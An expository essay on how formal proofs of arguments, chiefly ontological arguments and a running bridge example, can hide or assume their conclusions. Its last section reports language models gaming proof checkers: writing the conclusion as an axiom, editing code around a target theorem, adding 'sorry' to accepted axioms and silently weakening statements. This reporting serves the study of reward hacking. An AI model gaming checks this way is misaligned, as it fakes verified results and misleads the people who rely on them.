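The same version also produces a false positive. Its conclusion is that some being is both G and R, which immediately entails that some being is G. That is ExUnd, so the strict test flags ExUnd. Rushby admits that the accusation is unreasonable, because the argument needs ExUnd to supply the being that the conclusion is about. Any argument of this shape has the problem:

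> Some lorry is in the depot, and every lorry in the depot is heavy.  
> So some lorry in the depot is heavy.

The conclusion entails the first premise, although anybody can check that premise by looking into the depot. Rushby excuses ExUnd in Oppenheimer and Zalta's version on procedural grounds, because PVS needs the premise to establish that "the greatest being" refers to something before it will accept the conclusion as well-formed. This defense does not apply to Eder and Ramharter's version, so only human judgment can clear the premise there of begging the question.

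### Premises that fit the last gap

Eder and Ramharter were not satisfied with Greater1 either, because it tells us nothing about what makes one being greater than another apart from its contrived link with existence. They replaced it with two premises:

> Ex_re: ∃x R(x)  
> Greater2: ∀x ∀y ((R(x) and ¬R(y)) → x is greater than y)

According to Greater2, anything that exists in reality is greater than anything that does not. Douglas Walton had earlier objected that this would make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. Another false positive of the strict test is Ex_re, the claim that something exists in reality. The conclusion entails Ex_re, but nobody needs a proof of God's existence to accept it.

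Greater2 passes the strict test, and Rushby found no plausible addition that would make it fail the weak one. Even adding the assumption that one of any two beings is greater does not make it fail. Suppose there are three beings, in descending order of greatness: a greatest being that exists in reality, an imaginary dragon, and a real speck of dust. The conclusion is true but Greater2 is false, because the imaginary dragon is greater than the real speck.

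Still, Greater2 together with Ex_re entails Greater1, which made Rushby suspicious, and while building the proof he noticed how neatly Greater2 fitted into it. Leave Greater2 out and start proving the conclusion:

1. ExUnd supplies a being g than which nothing is greater. Ex_re supplies a being r that exists in reality.
2. It is enough to show that g exists in reality.
3. Nothing is greater than g, so in particular r is not.
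4. The proof would be complete if we knew that, should r exist in reality and g not, r would be greater than g.

Replacing r and g in the last line with "any x" and "any y" gives Greater2, word for word. PVS can perform this generalization itself. Rushby argues that the state of the proof after routine steps fairly represents what a reader knows after taking in the other premises. A premise that exactly fills the remaining gap looks as if someone wrote it by working backwards from the proof, and he doubts that anyone could believe it independently.

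The result of the indirect test depends on which steps count as routine. Rushby allows naming beings, expanding definitions, rearranging "and", "or" and "not", and making obvious choices, such as using g rather than r in step 2. He excludes choices that take real insight. Suppose we try to prove the bridge argument's conclusion without the rule about damage. Let c be a heavy lorry. Premise 1 implies that c damages the bridge. The proof still lacks "if c is a heavy lorry and damages the bridge, c should be barred", which generalizes to the narrower rule. But a prover might discard "c is a heavy lorry" after using it. The proof would then lack "if c damages the bridge, c should be barred", which generalizes to the general rule. So the test would flag one rule or the other depending on whether the prover discards that fact.

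Rushby looked for a definition of indirect question-begging that does not depend on the prover. Requiring the premise Q to be equivalent to "if P, then C" would be too narrow, because it would exclude Greater2, which is stronger than that conditional. Requiring only that Q *entail* the conditional would be too broad, because by the deduction theorem every premise that makes an argument valid does so. He suggests counting a premise as question-begging only if it entails the conditional by rearrangement and the expansion of definitions. Greater2 is then a borderline case, because deriving the conditional from it also takes some easy reasoning about "every" and "some".

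Rushby finds the same exact fit in more elaborate formalizations. In one by Eder and Ramharter, a being is greater than another if it has all the other's greatness-making properties and at least one more. They assume that for every set of such properties, some being in the understanding has exactly those. If Anselm's being did not exist in reality, some being would have the same properties plus existence, and would therefore be greater. Richard Campbell rejects the assumption as false because some properties are incompatible. A being could not be both perfectly just and perfectly merciful if justice demands the full punishment and mercy reduces it. Rushby draws on Campbell's work for a weaker premise, that for every being that does not exist in reality there is one just like it that does. He flags this premise too, because it is exactly what the proof needs at the crucial step, but it is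 also close to what Anselm wrote. A good fit may therefore be evidence that an author worked backwards, or that the formalizer found the premise the author was using. Rushby is willing to excuse a premise that its author proposed for conceptual reasons, and his slides describe indirect begging as "not a smoking gun". He has reached similar conclusions about modal versions of the argument, which reason about possibility and necessity.

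### Gaunilo's island

Rushby's vacuity test checks whether a proof still goes through when its key term has no definition. In Eder and Ramharter's first version the key term is G, which they define as "no being is greater than x". Greater1 contains that definition in negated form, so we can put G back and turn the premise around to get "every G exists in reality". The whole argument then fits into a few lines of Lean:

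```
example {V : Type} (G R : V → Prop)
    (exUnd : ∃ x, G x)
    (greater1 : ∀ x, G x → R x) :
    ∃ x, G x ∧ R x :=
  exUnd.elim (fun x h => ⟨x, h, greater1 x h⟩)
```

The formalization no longer mentions greatness, so G can mean anything. Gaunilo, a contemporary of Anselm, had objected that an argument of the same form would prove the existence of a most perfect island. If G means "is the most perfect island", the proof above does prove that such an island exists. Rushby calls such a formalization *vacuous* and considers this a more serious defect than begging the question.

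He thinks the original version inherits the defect because anyone can build it from the vacuous one:

1. Introduce G and R without giving them a meaning.
2. Assume that something is G, and choose as the conclusion that something is both G and R.
3. Work out which further premise would yield this conclusion.
4. Give G a definition and write it out wherever G occurs in that premise.
5. Rearrange or strengthen the premise, taking care that the argument stays valid.

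Rushby does not accuse anyone of using this recipe, and assumes that the philosophers sincerely believed their premises. But he thinks we can no longer believe a premise once we see that the recipe produces it. Step 3 is familiar from argument reconstruction, where a formalizer fills a gap with whatever premise makes the argument valid. The recipe does not work on Oppenheimer and Zalta's version, because PVS cannot prove that exactly one being is G without the definition of G.

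The bridge argument also fails the vacuity test if the test is taken literally, because its proof would still work if its terms were replaced with unrelated ones. The test is informative only if a formalization includes a definition that readers would expect the proof to use. Even then, an unused definition can affect whether a premise is true. If the council defined "heavy" as "over 40 tonnes", the proof would never mention the figure, but premise 1 might be true of lorries over 40 tonnes and false of lorries over ten tonnes.

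Some of Anselm's defenders similarly reply that any island could be improved, so there is no island than which none is greater. The premise corresponding to ExUnd is then false for islands, whether or not it is true for God. The two sides disagree about whether the premises are credible, and the definition of God can affect that even though a vacuous proof does not use it.

### Oppenheimer and Zalta's objection

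The disagreement about Greater1 continued in print. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022), in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, respond to critics of their earlier formalization and defend a more refined one. In a passage that Rushby quotes, they object to his applying "begging the question" to premises, because the term "traditionally applies to arguments, not to premises".

Rushby replies that philosophers who make this charge against ontological arguments usually single out a premise. David Lewis, for instance, worried that the most attractive version of one of his own premises was circular. The strict test also covers the whole argument, since it compares the suspect premise with the conclusion in the context of all the other premises.

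Their second objection, as Rushby reports it, starts from an argument they consider perfectly good, with the premises "A if and only if B" and "B if and only if C" and the conclusion "C if and only if A". If we add A as a third premise and change the conclusion to C, they expect Rushby to say the new argument begs the question, even though it is equivalent to the old one. Rushby answers that he is at least consistent, because his test also flags the original, since "B if and only if C" is equivalent to the conclusion given "A if and only if B".

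That answer removes the charge of inconsistency at some cost. Consider an argument of the same form:

> The pump runs exactly when the float is up, and the float is up exactly when the cellar is flooded.  
> So the pump runs exactly when the cellar is flooded.

A plumber could learn the first premise from the wiring and the second by measuring the float, without seeing the pump run in a flooded cellar, yet the strict test flags both. Rushby agrees that his tests do not discriminate enough. He offers them as a way to find where an argument may already assume its conclusion, and leaves readers to judge whether it does.

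### Detectors that treat every fallacy as invalid

Rushby's tests take some work to apply, and automated systems usually do something simpler. Some search for the conclusion among the premises, as *ReviewScore* does with a language model. A search for the same formula misses the narrower rule about lorries and every empty repair, because neither is the conclusion. Other systems do not check for circularity, and classify an argument as fallacious only if its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

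*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes NL2FOL, a system of the latter kind. NL2FOL uses language models to split a text into claims and a conclusion. It identifies the things and properties that the text mentions, and adds background knowledge by checking whether one property entails another. It then combines everything into a formula of the form "if the claims, then the conclusion", and a solver tests whether the formula is valid. If it is, NL2FOL reports a valid statement; otherwise, it reports a logical fallacy.

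The simplest circular argument, "A, so A", is valid, so NL2FOL should not report it as a fallacy. Improving the translation would not help, because an accurate translation guarantees this result. The system can report a circular argument as a fallacy only if it translates the argument badly. Suppose an author argues that lorries should be barred from the bridge because they have no business on it. The model may translate the two phrases as unrelated predicates, in which case the solver will find a counterexample and NL2FOL would report a fallacy for the wrong reason. If the background-knowledge step equates the two phrases, it will add the missing link and NL2FOL will classify the argument as valid.

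In one example from the paper, NL2FOL classified a fallacy as valid after translating it into a formula with identical premise and conclusion. The text, "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet", is an appeal to popularity that leaves its conclusion unstated. NL2FOL translated it as "if someone is doing something, then someone is doing something". Lalwani and colleagues attribute the error to an imprecise language model, which failed to detect that the text contained no separate claim.

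The tests of NL2FOL used two collections of fallacies, one with 2,449 examples taken mostly from quiz websites and one with 1,079 from climate news. "Circular claim" is one of the 13 classes in these collections. The valid statements were pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second. With GPT-4o, NL2FOL found 82% of the fallacies in the quiz data and 80% in the climate data, with F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.80. Prompting GPT-4o directly gave F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.58.

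The paper reports these results for all classes together and gives no separate figure for circular claims. The system could have found 82% of the fallacies while missing every circular argument, provided that circular arguments make up no more than 18% of the examples. The researchers examined 100 of the system's errors and traced 54 to the background-knowledge step. They point out that a missing piece of background knowledge can make a valid statement look fallacious, and that a wrongly added one can make a fallacy look valid. In the second case, the system has written the bridging premise that the argument needed.

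### A definition in Prolog

A program can also represent the dependence between claims directly. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, do this in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. Their system, SmartyPat, generates fallacious sentences for testing language models. Under its rule for begging the question, an argument A for a claim X begs the question if three facts hold:

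1. A is the argument for X.
2. The explicit meaning of A is E.
3. E relies on X.

In their example, X is the claim that the Bible is true, and A is the claim that it is the word of God. They give the explicit meaning of A as the Bible's assertion that God exists, which relies on the Bible being true. Prolog combines the three facts and detects a circle.

The rule resembles the dependence account of begging the question, and unlike Rushby's tests it does not look for a logical relation between premise and conclusion. It could therefore distinguish a manager who has only Smith's word about Jones from one who has known Jones for twenty years, but only because somebody has already entered the third fact, that E relies on X, which is the point in dispute. In SmartyPat, Claude 3.7 writes the new facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these may not always fit the intended relations, so the labels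 on the resulting sentences may sometimes be wrong.

This works well for generating examples. GPT-4o rated how clearly the sentences displayed the intended fallacy on a scale from 0 to 3, and the question-begging sentences averaged 2.97, compared with 2.10 for sentences from a plain prompt. Nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 then labeled the fallacies in SmartyPat's sentences and in human-written posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions. On average, they included the label "begging the question" for 96% of the generated sentences that should have had it, but for only 60% of such posts. The percentages for the posts are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven posts should have had the label, so the 60% average is very uncertain.

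The generated sentences may be easier because they all follow the same three-fact pattern. The models also raised many false alarms about harmless text. For example, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking reported a fallacy in the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board, calling the rule too general.

Applying SmartyPat's rule to the bridge argument would require a fact stating whether the principle "whatever damages the bridge should be barred" relies on the wish to bar lorries. A councillor could investigate this by asking whether the author would also bar the salt spreader, but Prolog would accept whichever answer she entered.

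## Conclusions hidden in definitions, predicate names, the choice of logic and contradictory premises

Someone can read every premise of a formal argument and still miss where the conclusion is assumed. It may be in a definition they skipped, a predicate name they read in its everyday sense, or the rules of the logic. If the premises contradict one another, every conclusion follows from them in classical logic, including the one the author wanted.

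### Loaded definitions

Suppose the author of the bridge argument defines "damages the bridge" as "ought to be kept off the bridge". With B(x) again for "x should be barred", the Lean version becomes:

```
def Damages {V : Type} (B : V → Prop) (x : V) : Prop := B x

example {V : Type} (H B : V → Prop)
    (p1 : ∀ x, H x → Damages B x) :
    ∀ x, H x → B x := p1
```

The proof consists only of the premise. Lean accepts it by *unfolding* the definition, replacing `Damages B x` with `B x`, which turns the premise into the conclusion. The old second premise is now redundant, since it would unfold to "whatever should be barred should be barred".

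A reader who skips the definition may think the argument has improved, because it has one premise instead of two and that premise seems to be about masonry. An engineer's crack-gauge readings might confirm the premise in its everyday sense, but the proof uses it in the defined sense. Having Lean list the axioms behind the proof would not reveal the problem, because a definition is not an axiom.

A definition can also combine a factual claim with the conclusion. If "damages" means "wears down the arches and ought to be kept off", the premise becomes "every heavy lorry wears down the arches and ought to be kept off". The gauge can confirm the part about wear, and a reader may think it confirms the rest. Like the premise padded with "Paris is in France", this one passes Rushby's strict test but not Barker's simpler one.

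A text search for the conclusion among the premises would miss both versions. A reader can expose them by replacing every term the author defined for this argument with its definition, repeating until none is left, and only then judging the premises.

### Wishful mnemonics

Many predicates in formalized prose have only a name and a gloss, with no definition. AI researchers had a similar problem with the names they gave to parts of their programs. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, he objected to names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and recommended a meaningless label such as G0034. With that label, a programmer who claims that the part understands something has to show it.

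Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists uncritical acceptance of wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), gives an example. People naturally say that a program "reads" the texts it extracts information from, and may then believe that it does something close to what human readers do.

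The name `Damages` can mislead readers of a proof in the same way. Without a definition, `Damages` in the original bridge argument could stand for any property D that makes both premises true: every heavy lorry has D, and everything with D should be barred. If every heavy lorry should be barred, the property of being a heavy lorry makes both true. If some heavy lorry should not be barred, no property does. So the claim that *some* property D makes both premises true is equivalent to the conclusion. The argument offers more than its conclusion only if readers have another way to tell whether a lorry damages the bridge.

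Engineers can check for damage by looking for cracks. But suppose the author had written "heavy lorries are incompatible with the character of the bridge, and whatever is incompatible with its character should be barred". The formulas would be the same, yet the council might have no test for incompatibility except whether it wanted to bar the vehicle.

### One symbol for two meanings

A single name can also cover two meanings. Suppose that heavy lorries scuff the road surface but do not weaken the arches, and that people call both kinds of harm "damage". Every heavy lorry damages the bridge in the sense of scuffing it, and anything that damages it in the sense of weakening the arches should be barred. A formalizer who writes D for both senses gets the original valid argument, and each premise is true in its intended sense.

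An interpretation, however, gives D one meaning throughout. If D means scuffing, premise 2 is false, because bicycles scuff the surface too and nobody needs to bar them. If D means weakening the arches, premise 1 is false. The argument is valid but unsound either way, and it looks sound only to someone who changes the meaning of D between premises, which is called *equivocation*.

With S for "scuffs the surface" and W for "weakens the arches", the argument is invalid:

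> Premise 1: ∀x (H(x) → S(x))  
> Premise 2: ∀x (W(x) → B(x))  
> Conclusion: ∀x (H(x) → B(x))

A solver will return a counterexample, such as a heavy lorry that scuffs the surface, does not weaken the arches and should not be barred. The author can restore validity by adding the premise "whatever scuffs the surface weakens the arches", but few people would accept it once they saw it written down.

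Replacing predicate names with neutral letters helps with both definitions and equivocation. Writing "every heavy lorry is K, where K means 'should be barred'" makes it easy to see that the premise is a recommendation, not an engineering finding. To expose an equivocation, the reader also has to give each occurrence of a predicate its own letter. With K₁ in premise 1 and K₂ in premise 2, the proof fails until somebody adds "whatever is K₁ is K₂". One person can then write down what K₁ must mean for premise 1 to be true, and another, who has not seen premise 1, can do the same for K₂ and premise 2. The solver shows that the proof needs the added link, but someone who understands the words has to judge whether the link holds.

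### What a logic assumes

Modal logics add symbols for "necessarily" (□) and "possibly" (◇). Logicians interpret them with possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. □G is true at a world if G is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇G is true there if G is true at one or more of them. Modal logics differ in their rules about which worlds are accessible from which. In *S5*, the usual logic for what could have been the case, each world is accessible from itself, if one world is accessible from another then the reverse also holds, and any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one.

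Let G be "God exists". In S5, "possibly, God necessarily exists" proves that God exists:

1. By the premise, some world v is accessible from ours, and □G is true at v.
2. So G is true at every world accessible from v.
3. Accessibility runs in both directions, so our world is accessible from v.
4. So G is true at our world.

An opponent can start from "possibly, God does not necessarily exist" and prove that God does not necessarily exist:

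1. By the premise, some world v is accessible from ours, and □G is false at v.
2. So G is false at some world u that is accessible from v.
3. Our world reaches u in two steps, and therefore in one.
4. So □G is false at our world.

If both sides agree that God exists necessarily if at all, the opponent can then conclude that God does not exist. An undecided listener might grant either premise, since people often say "possibly" when they mean "for all I know". But in S5 the two premises contradict each other, and granting either one settles whether God necessarily exists.

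The first derivation relies on accessibility running in both directions, which is called *symmetry*. Lean has no built-in modal logic, so a formalizer has to state the assumption:

```
example {W : Type} (R : W → W → Prop) (G : W → Prop)
    (symm : ∀ w v, R w v → R v w)
    (w : W) (poss : ∃ v, R w v ∧ ∀ u, R v u → G u) :
    G w :=
  poss.elim (fun v h => h.2 w (symm w v h.1))
```

Here R w v means that v is accessible from w. In a system with S5 built in, the line beginning with `symm` would not appear among the premises.

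Rushby (2022) found this assumption through a failed proof in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*. He examined five published formalizations of an argument in chapter III of the *Proslogion*. The simplest has two premises: if God exists, God necessarily exists (Anselm's Principle), and God possibly exists. When he tried to prove in PVS that God exists, the proof stalled where he had one world accessible from another but needed the reverse. He completed the proof by adding symmetry.

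Given symmetry, Anselm's Principle reduces to "if God possibly exists, God exists". This is an empty repair because it only links the other premise, "God possibly exists", to the conclusion. Rushby found the same pattern in all five versions and called the reasoning trivial. In a later addendum, he concedes that the deduction theorem allows a similar rearrangement of any valid argument, but he calls this one trivial because its premises and conclusion express the pattern so directly.

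Rushby accepts S5 itself as the right logic for necessity and thinks the philosopher Robert Kane worried too much about symmetry. That is reasonable if "possibly" is about what could have been. But Anselm wrote about what we can *conceive*, and showing that conceivability obeys the same rules takes a further argument. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) notes that critics of Kurt Gödel's argument for God's existence have objected to the strength of S5.

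Authors can also move an assumption out of the logic and into the premises. In 2021 Andrzej Biłat proposed alternatives to Anselm's Principle that need fewer modal rules. One of them, "if God does not exist, God does not possibly exist", needs none. Rushby replies that applying the discarded rules to the usual premises produces these new ones, so the assumptions are still there and the new premises are less plausible. Assumptions can also be put in definitions. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) defines "necessarily" in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL as "true at every world" and then derives the characteristic axioms of S5 as theorems, so S5 would not appear in a list of the axioms it assumes.

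Even entering a premise as an axiom can strengthen it. Many modal systems include the rule of *necessitation*, which derives "necessarily p" from p. The rule is safe if p is true at every world. But if someone enters "heavy lorries damage the bridge" as an axiom, the rule yields "necessarily, heavy lorries damage the bridge", even though an engineer's measurements would support the claim only for the actual world. *Logic of the Ontological Argument* (2022) points out that unrestricted necessitation in S5 requires axioms that hold globally, and that neither Gödel nor his commentators specified whether his did.

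Removing the logic's rules one at a time and rerunning the proof reveals assumptions of this kind. If the proof fails without a rule, the reader should see that rule listed with the premises and ask whether it fits the meaning of "possibly" in the original text.

### Premises that contradict one another

The premises of a valid argument can support its conclusion only if they can all be true. These cannot:

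> Whatever crosses the bridge damages it.  
> Whatever damages the bridge should be barred.  
> The school bus crosses the bridge.  
> The school bus should not be barred.

Each sentence might win a vote in the council, but the first three entail that the bus should be barred. No interpretation makes all four true, so none makes them true and a given conclusion false. By the definition of validity, every conclusion follows. Logicians call this *explosion*, and it takes only a few steps to prove, for instance, that every goldfish should be archbishop:

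1. The school bus should be barred. (This follows from the first three premises.)
2. So the school bus should be barred or every goldfish should be archbishop.
3. The school bus should not be barred. (This is the fourth premise.)
4. So every goldfish should be archbishop.

Step 2 is correct because "A or B" is true whenever A is, and step 4 eliminates one of two alternatives, as the engineer did with frost. Some logicians have designed *paraconsistent* logics that block the derivation by giving up one of these steps, but Lean, PVS and the usual solvers allow both.

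A solver can test whether the premises contradict one another by checking them without the negated conclusion. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the premises are contradictory, and the certificate for the original argument does not support the conclusion.

### Gödel's axioms for God's existence

Contradictions can be much harder to see. In 1970 Gödel, one of the twentieth century's leading logicians, wrote down an ontological argument based on the idea of a "positive" property, which he left undefined. One property *entails* another here if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second. His definitions are:

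- A being is *God-like* if it has every positive property.
- A property is an *essence* of a being if it entails every property that the being has.
- A being *necessarily exists* if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has it.

Three of his axioms are enough to produce a contradiction: either a property or its negation is positive, but not both; necessary existence is positive; and any property that a positive property entails is positive.

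In S5 the contradiction arises as follows:

1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It entails every property, because there could never be a counterexample.
2. By Gödel's definition it is therefore an essence of every being.
3. A being could necessarily exist only if something were different from itself. So nothing could necessarily exist.
4. Necessary existence is then also a property that nothing could have, so it entails every property.
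5. Since necessary existence is positive, every property is positive, including some property and its negation. This contradicts the first axiom.

The automated prover LEO-II found the contradiction, which *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) describes as previously unknown. The logician Dana Scott had already avoided it in his version of the argument from about 1972 by adding to the definition of essence the requirement that the being have the property. Nothing is different from itself, so step 2 fails under his definition. Scott's axioms are consistent, and researchers have verified his argument in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

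Benzmüller (2026) rechecked these results in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*. He translated a collection of formal theories from Isabelle/HOL with Claude's help, and a separate program confirmed that all 548 pairs of statements were identical. The contradiction in Gödel's axioms requires only one possible world and no rule about accessibility, so replacing S5 with a weaker modal logic would not make the axioms consistent.

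Benzmüller also turned 294 theorems from the collection into test problems for automated provers. For 227 of them, at least one of six provers found a proof within ten seconds. But 24 of those 227 came from the theories with Gödel's contradictory axioms, from which anything can be proved, so he also gives the result without those theories, 203 out of 270. The prover E derived the contradiction in all three versions of the axioms, and the quickest took eight seconds.

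### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms still have a startling consequence, which Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1987 for Gödel's argument. They imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result known as *modal collapse*. Suppose that a lorry crossed the bridge on Tuesday:

1. The argument proves that there is a God-like being. That being has the property of being such that a lorry crossed the bridge on Tuesday.
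2. Being God-like is an essence of it, so, necessarily, every God-like being has this property.
3. The argument also proves that, necessarily, there is a God-like being.
4. So, necessarily, a lorry crossed the bridge on Tuesday.

Most people think the driver could have stayed at home. The councillor rejected a premise because she rejected the conclusion, and they can use the certificate in the same way. If Tuesday's crossing was not necessary, at least one of Scott's axioms is false or the logic is wrong for the subject. Some philosophers accept the consequence that every truth is necessary, and Srećko Kovač argued in 2012 that Gödel may even have intended it. If every truth is necessary, "God necessarily exists" adds nothing to "God exists".

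Dropping symmetry from the logic avoids modal collapse but also loses the conclusion that God necessarily exists. Benzmüller's Lean proofs of modal collapse and of God's necessary existence from Scott's axioms both use symmetry and no other condition on accessibility. In S4, which is S5 without symmetry, a model finder has produced a counterexample to each. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* instead changes the axioms, which avoids the collapse and requires only minimal assumptions about the modal logic.

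### What a consistency check can find

A set of premises is consistent if at least one interpretation makes them all true. The premises are true only if the *intended* interpretation does so. For example, "Every lorry is electric" is false but consistent, because it would be true if "lorry" meant "electric car". A consistency check therefore catches premises that could not all be true whatever their words meant, but it does not catch a single false premise like this one.

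It can even pass premises that sound contradictory:

> Every heavy lorry damages the bridge.  
> No heavy lorry damages the bridge.

Both are true in first-order logic if there are no heavy lorries, so a solver reports them as consistent. They also entail that every heavy lorry should be barred, since there is none to be an exception. To catch this, the formalizer has to add "there is at least one heavy lorry" before running the check.

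The model finder Nitpick found that a repaired version of Gödel's axioms holds in a model with one possible world and one being. This shows that the axioms are consistent, but it gives no reason to think they are true of our world, which contains more than one being.

The check may also run forever. If first-order premises are contradictory, a suitable prover will eventually find a contradiction. If they are consistent, its search may never end. A model finder that tries larger and larger finite collections of objects can settle many of these cases, but not this one:

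> There is a lorry, and for every lorry there is a heavier lorry.  
> If one lorry is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, then the first is heavier than the third.  
> No lorry is heavier than itself.

Only an infinite fleet makes these sentences true, so a search through finite fleets would run forever without success. Gödel's argument uses *higher-order logic*, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects. Under the standard interpretation of that logic, no program can detect every set of premises that cannot all be true.

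Nitpick reported only that it had found no model of Gödel's contradictory axioms, and it might report the same for consistent axioms whose models are too large. Its search for counterexamples to ten statements in Benzmüller's collection also ended without a result, and automated provers failed to prove those statements. A companion article of 2026 has since proved all ten.

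## What language models do when they write both the premises and the proof

When one language model writes both the axioms and the proof, it can prove any conclusion by choosing axioms that imply it, such as an empty repair or the conclusion itself. Whether models do this seems to depend on how developers train them and what users ask for.

### The cheapest route to a proof

Suppose developers train a model to formalize arguments and give it a reward whenever Lean accepts its output. For the bridge argument, the model could translate both premises and find the proof. It could also declare the predicates and write this:

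```
axiom shortcut : ∀ x, HeavyLorry x → ShouldBeBarred x
theorem goal : ∀ x, HeavyLorry x → ShouldBeBarred x := shortcut
```

If the conclusion does not follow from the text, no faithful translation has a proof, so a model can earn the reward only by a trick of this kind.

Some common training methods also amplify rare successes. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If an accepted proof gets a reward of 1, any other attempt gets 0, and a share p of the attempts succeeds, then each success scores √((1 − p)/p). This score is 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 3.9 when one in sixteen does. So if fifteen honest attempts fail and one succeeds by assuming the conclusion, training reinforces that attempt almost four times as strongly as it would a proof that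 half the attempts found. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write code for graphics processors, describes this effect. When a task was too hard for the model, the "hacked" outputs were probably the only ones that got a reward.

This argument predicts what will happen in training under a particular reward. It assumes that the model sometimes finds the shortcut by chance and that the reward does not penalize it. A trained model may behave differently, especially if its user accepts "this does not follow" as an answer.

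### Cheating in training and in use

The prediction came true in the training of a model that proves given theorems in Lean. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a March 2026 report by Meituan's LongCat team, the share of successful attempts suddenly shot up around the 80th training step. The reward required that the code compile and that the target theorem stay the same, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, and it had learned to cheat there. The developers wrote a stricter check that inspects the structure of the code, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two resulting models on 1,024 problems:

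| Checks that the proof passes | Trained with the flawed reward | Trained with the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| It also leaves the target theorem unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| It also contains no detected cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The flawed reward produced more proofs that compiled but fewer genuine ones. These figures cover every kind of cheating the stricter check detects, not only added axioms.

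A better reward can prevent the problem. *FormaRL* (2025) trains models to translate mathematical problems into Lean, rewarding a translation only if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the original. The paper reports no evidence that the model gamed this reward, but without the consistency requirement, the model soon learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Other developers close such loopholes in advance. *AuXSpec* (2026) penalizes axiom declarations because they let an output compile without the checks that later stages rely on. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for descriptions of a program that are true of any program, since these could otherwise score higher than a meaningful description that fails verification.

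Finished models sometimes take similar shortcuts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model instructing a program verifier to assume the property the model was supposed to prove, and calls adding assumptions a common form of cheating. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the most worrying behaviour was the model silently replacing the statements it had to prove with easier ones.

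Such cases can also be rare. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports one from a long Lean project. An automated check was failing because a proof was incomplete, so an AI agent added the placeholder `sorry` to the check's list of accepted axioms. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later. The project recorded no other case of an agent relaxing such a list.

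In all these projects the model worked on mathematics or software, usually with a theorem or program that someone else supplied. A model that formalizes ordinary prose has more freedom.

### Formalization gaming

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether models use this freedom to get proofs accepted. They define *formalization gaming* as unfaithful formalization that lets a proof succeed where a faithful one would have failed. The definition depends on the outcome rather than the model's intent, so even a careless mistranslation counts if the proof needs it.

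Their taxonomy has four categories of error. Each could help a bad argument for barring heavy lorries to pass:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Some of what damages the bridge should be barred" becomes "whatever damages the bridge should be barred". |
| Fabrication | The model adds the axiom "every heavy lorry should be barred". |
| Omission | "Whatever damages the bridge should be barred" loses its condition and becomes "everything should be barred". |
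| Contradiction | The axioms state both that the school bus damages the bridge and that it does not, so everything follows. |

Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean 4 and answer each with "True", "False" or "Uncertain". The problems included 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models saw the compiler's error messages and had up to three attempts, and the researchers ran every condition three times.

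In *single-pass generation*, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under one of three conditions:

- *Baseline:* The model chose its own answer after seeing worked examples of all three.
- *Directed:* The model tried to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. It could report "Failure", and the prompt included an example of this.
- *Nudged:* The instructions were the same, but the prompt left out the example of failure and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

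In *two-stage generation*, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this formalization and the English text, and had to write the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

### No systematic gaming in a single pass

Between 87% and 99% of single-pass outputs compiled, depending on the model, dataset and condition. The compilation rate is a weak measure of success because a file that lists axioms and proves nothing also compiles, and the prompt's example of an "Uncertain" answer was such a file. Compiler error messages do not necessarily improve the translation. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that detailed feedback reduced syntax errors without raising overall accuracy.

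When the models had no proof, they usually reported this. In the baseline condition they answered "Uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their "True" and "False" answers were correct. On FOLIO, where "Uncertain" is the right answer to 34% of problems, both models gave it about 43% of the time. When the instructions specified what to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases.

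Kim and colleagues first looked for gaming in single-pass outputs by examining proofs that led to a wrong "True" or "False". Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, classified 124 such errors and judged the formalization faithful in 95. Of the 29 unfaithful formalizations, 11 added common knowledge that was not in the text, and only two added the conclusion as an axiom. The hint in the nudged condition may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 errors there involved an unfaithful formalization, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions.

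They also looked for problems on which a model proved both the conclusion and its negation. These cases were poor evidence of gaming because some FOLIO problems have contradictory premises. In one set, James works in the lab and also neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job, so a model can prove anything from a faithful translation. After the researchers removed eight faulty problems, zero to four such cases remained on FOLIO for each model and condition. On Multi-LogiEval there were three to eleven, some caused by ambiguous questions.

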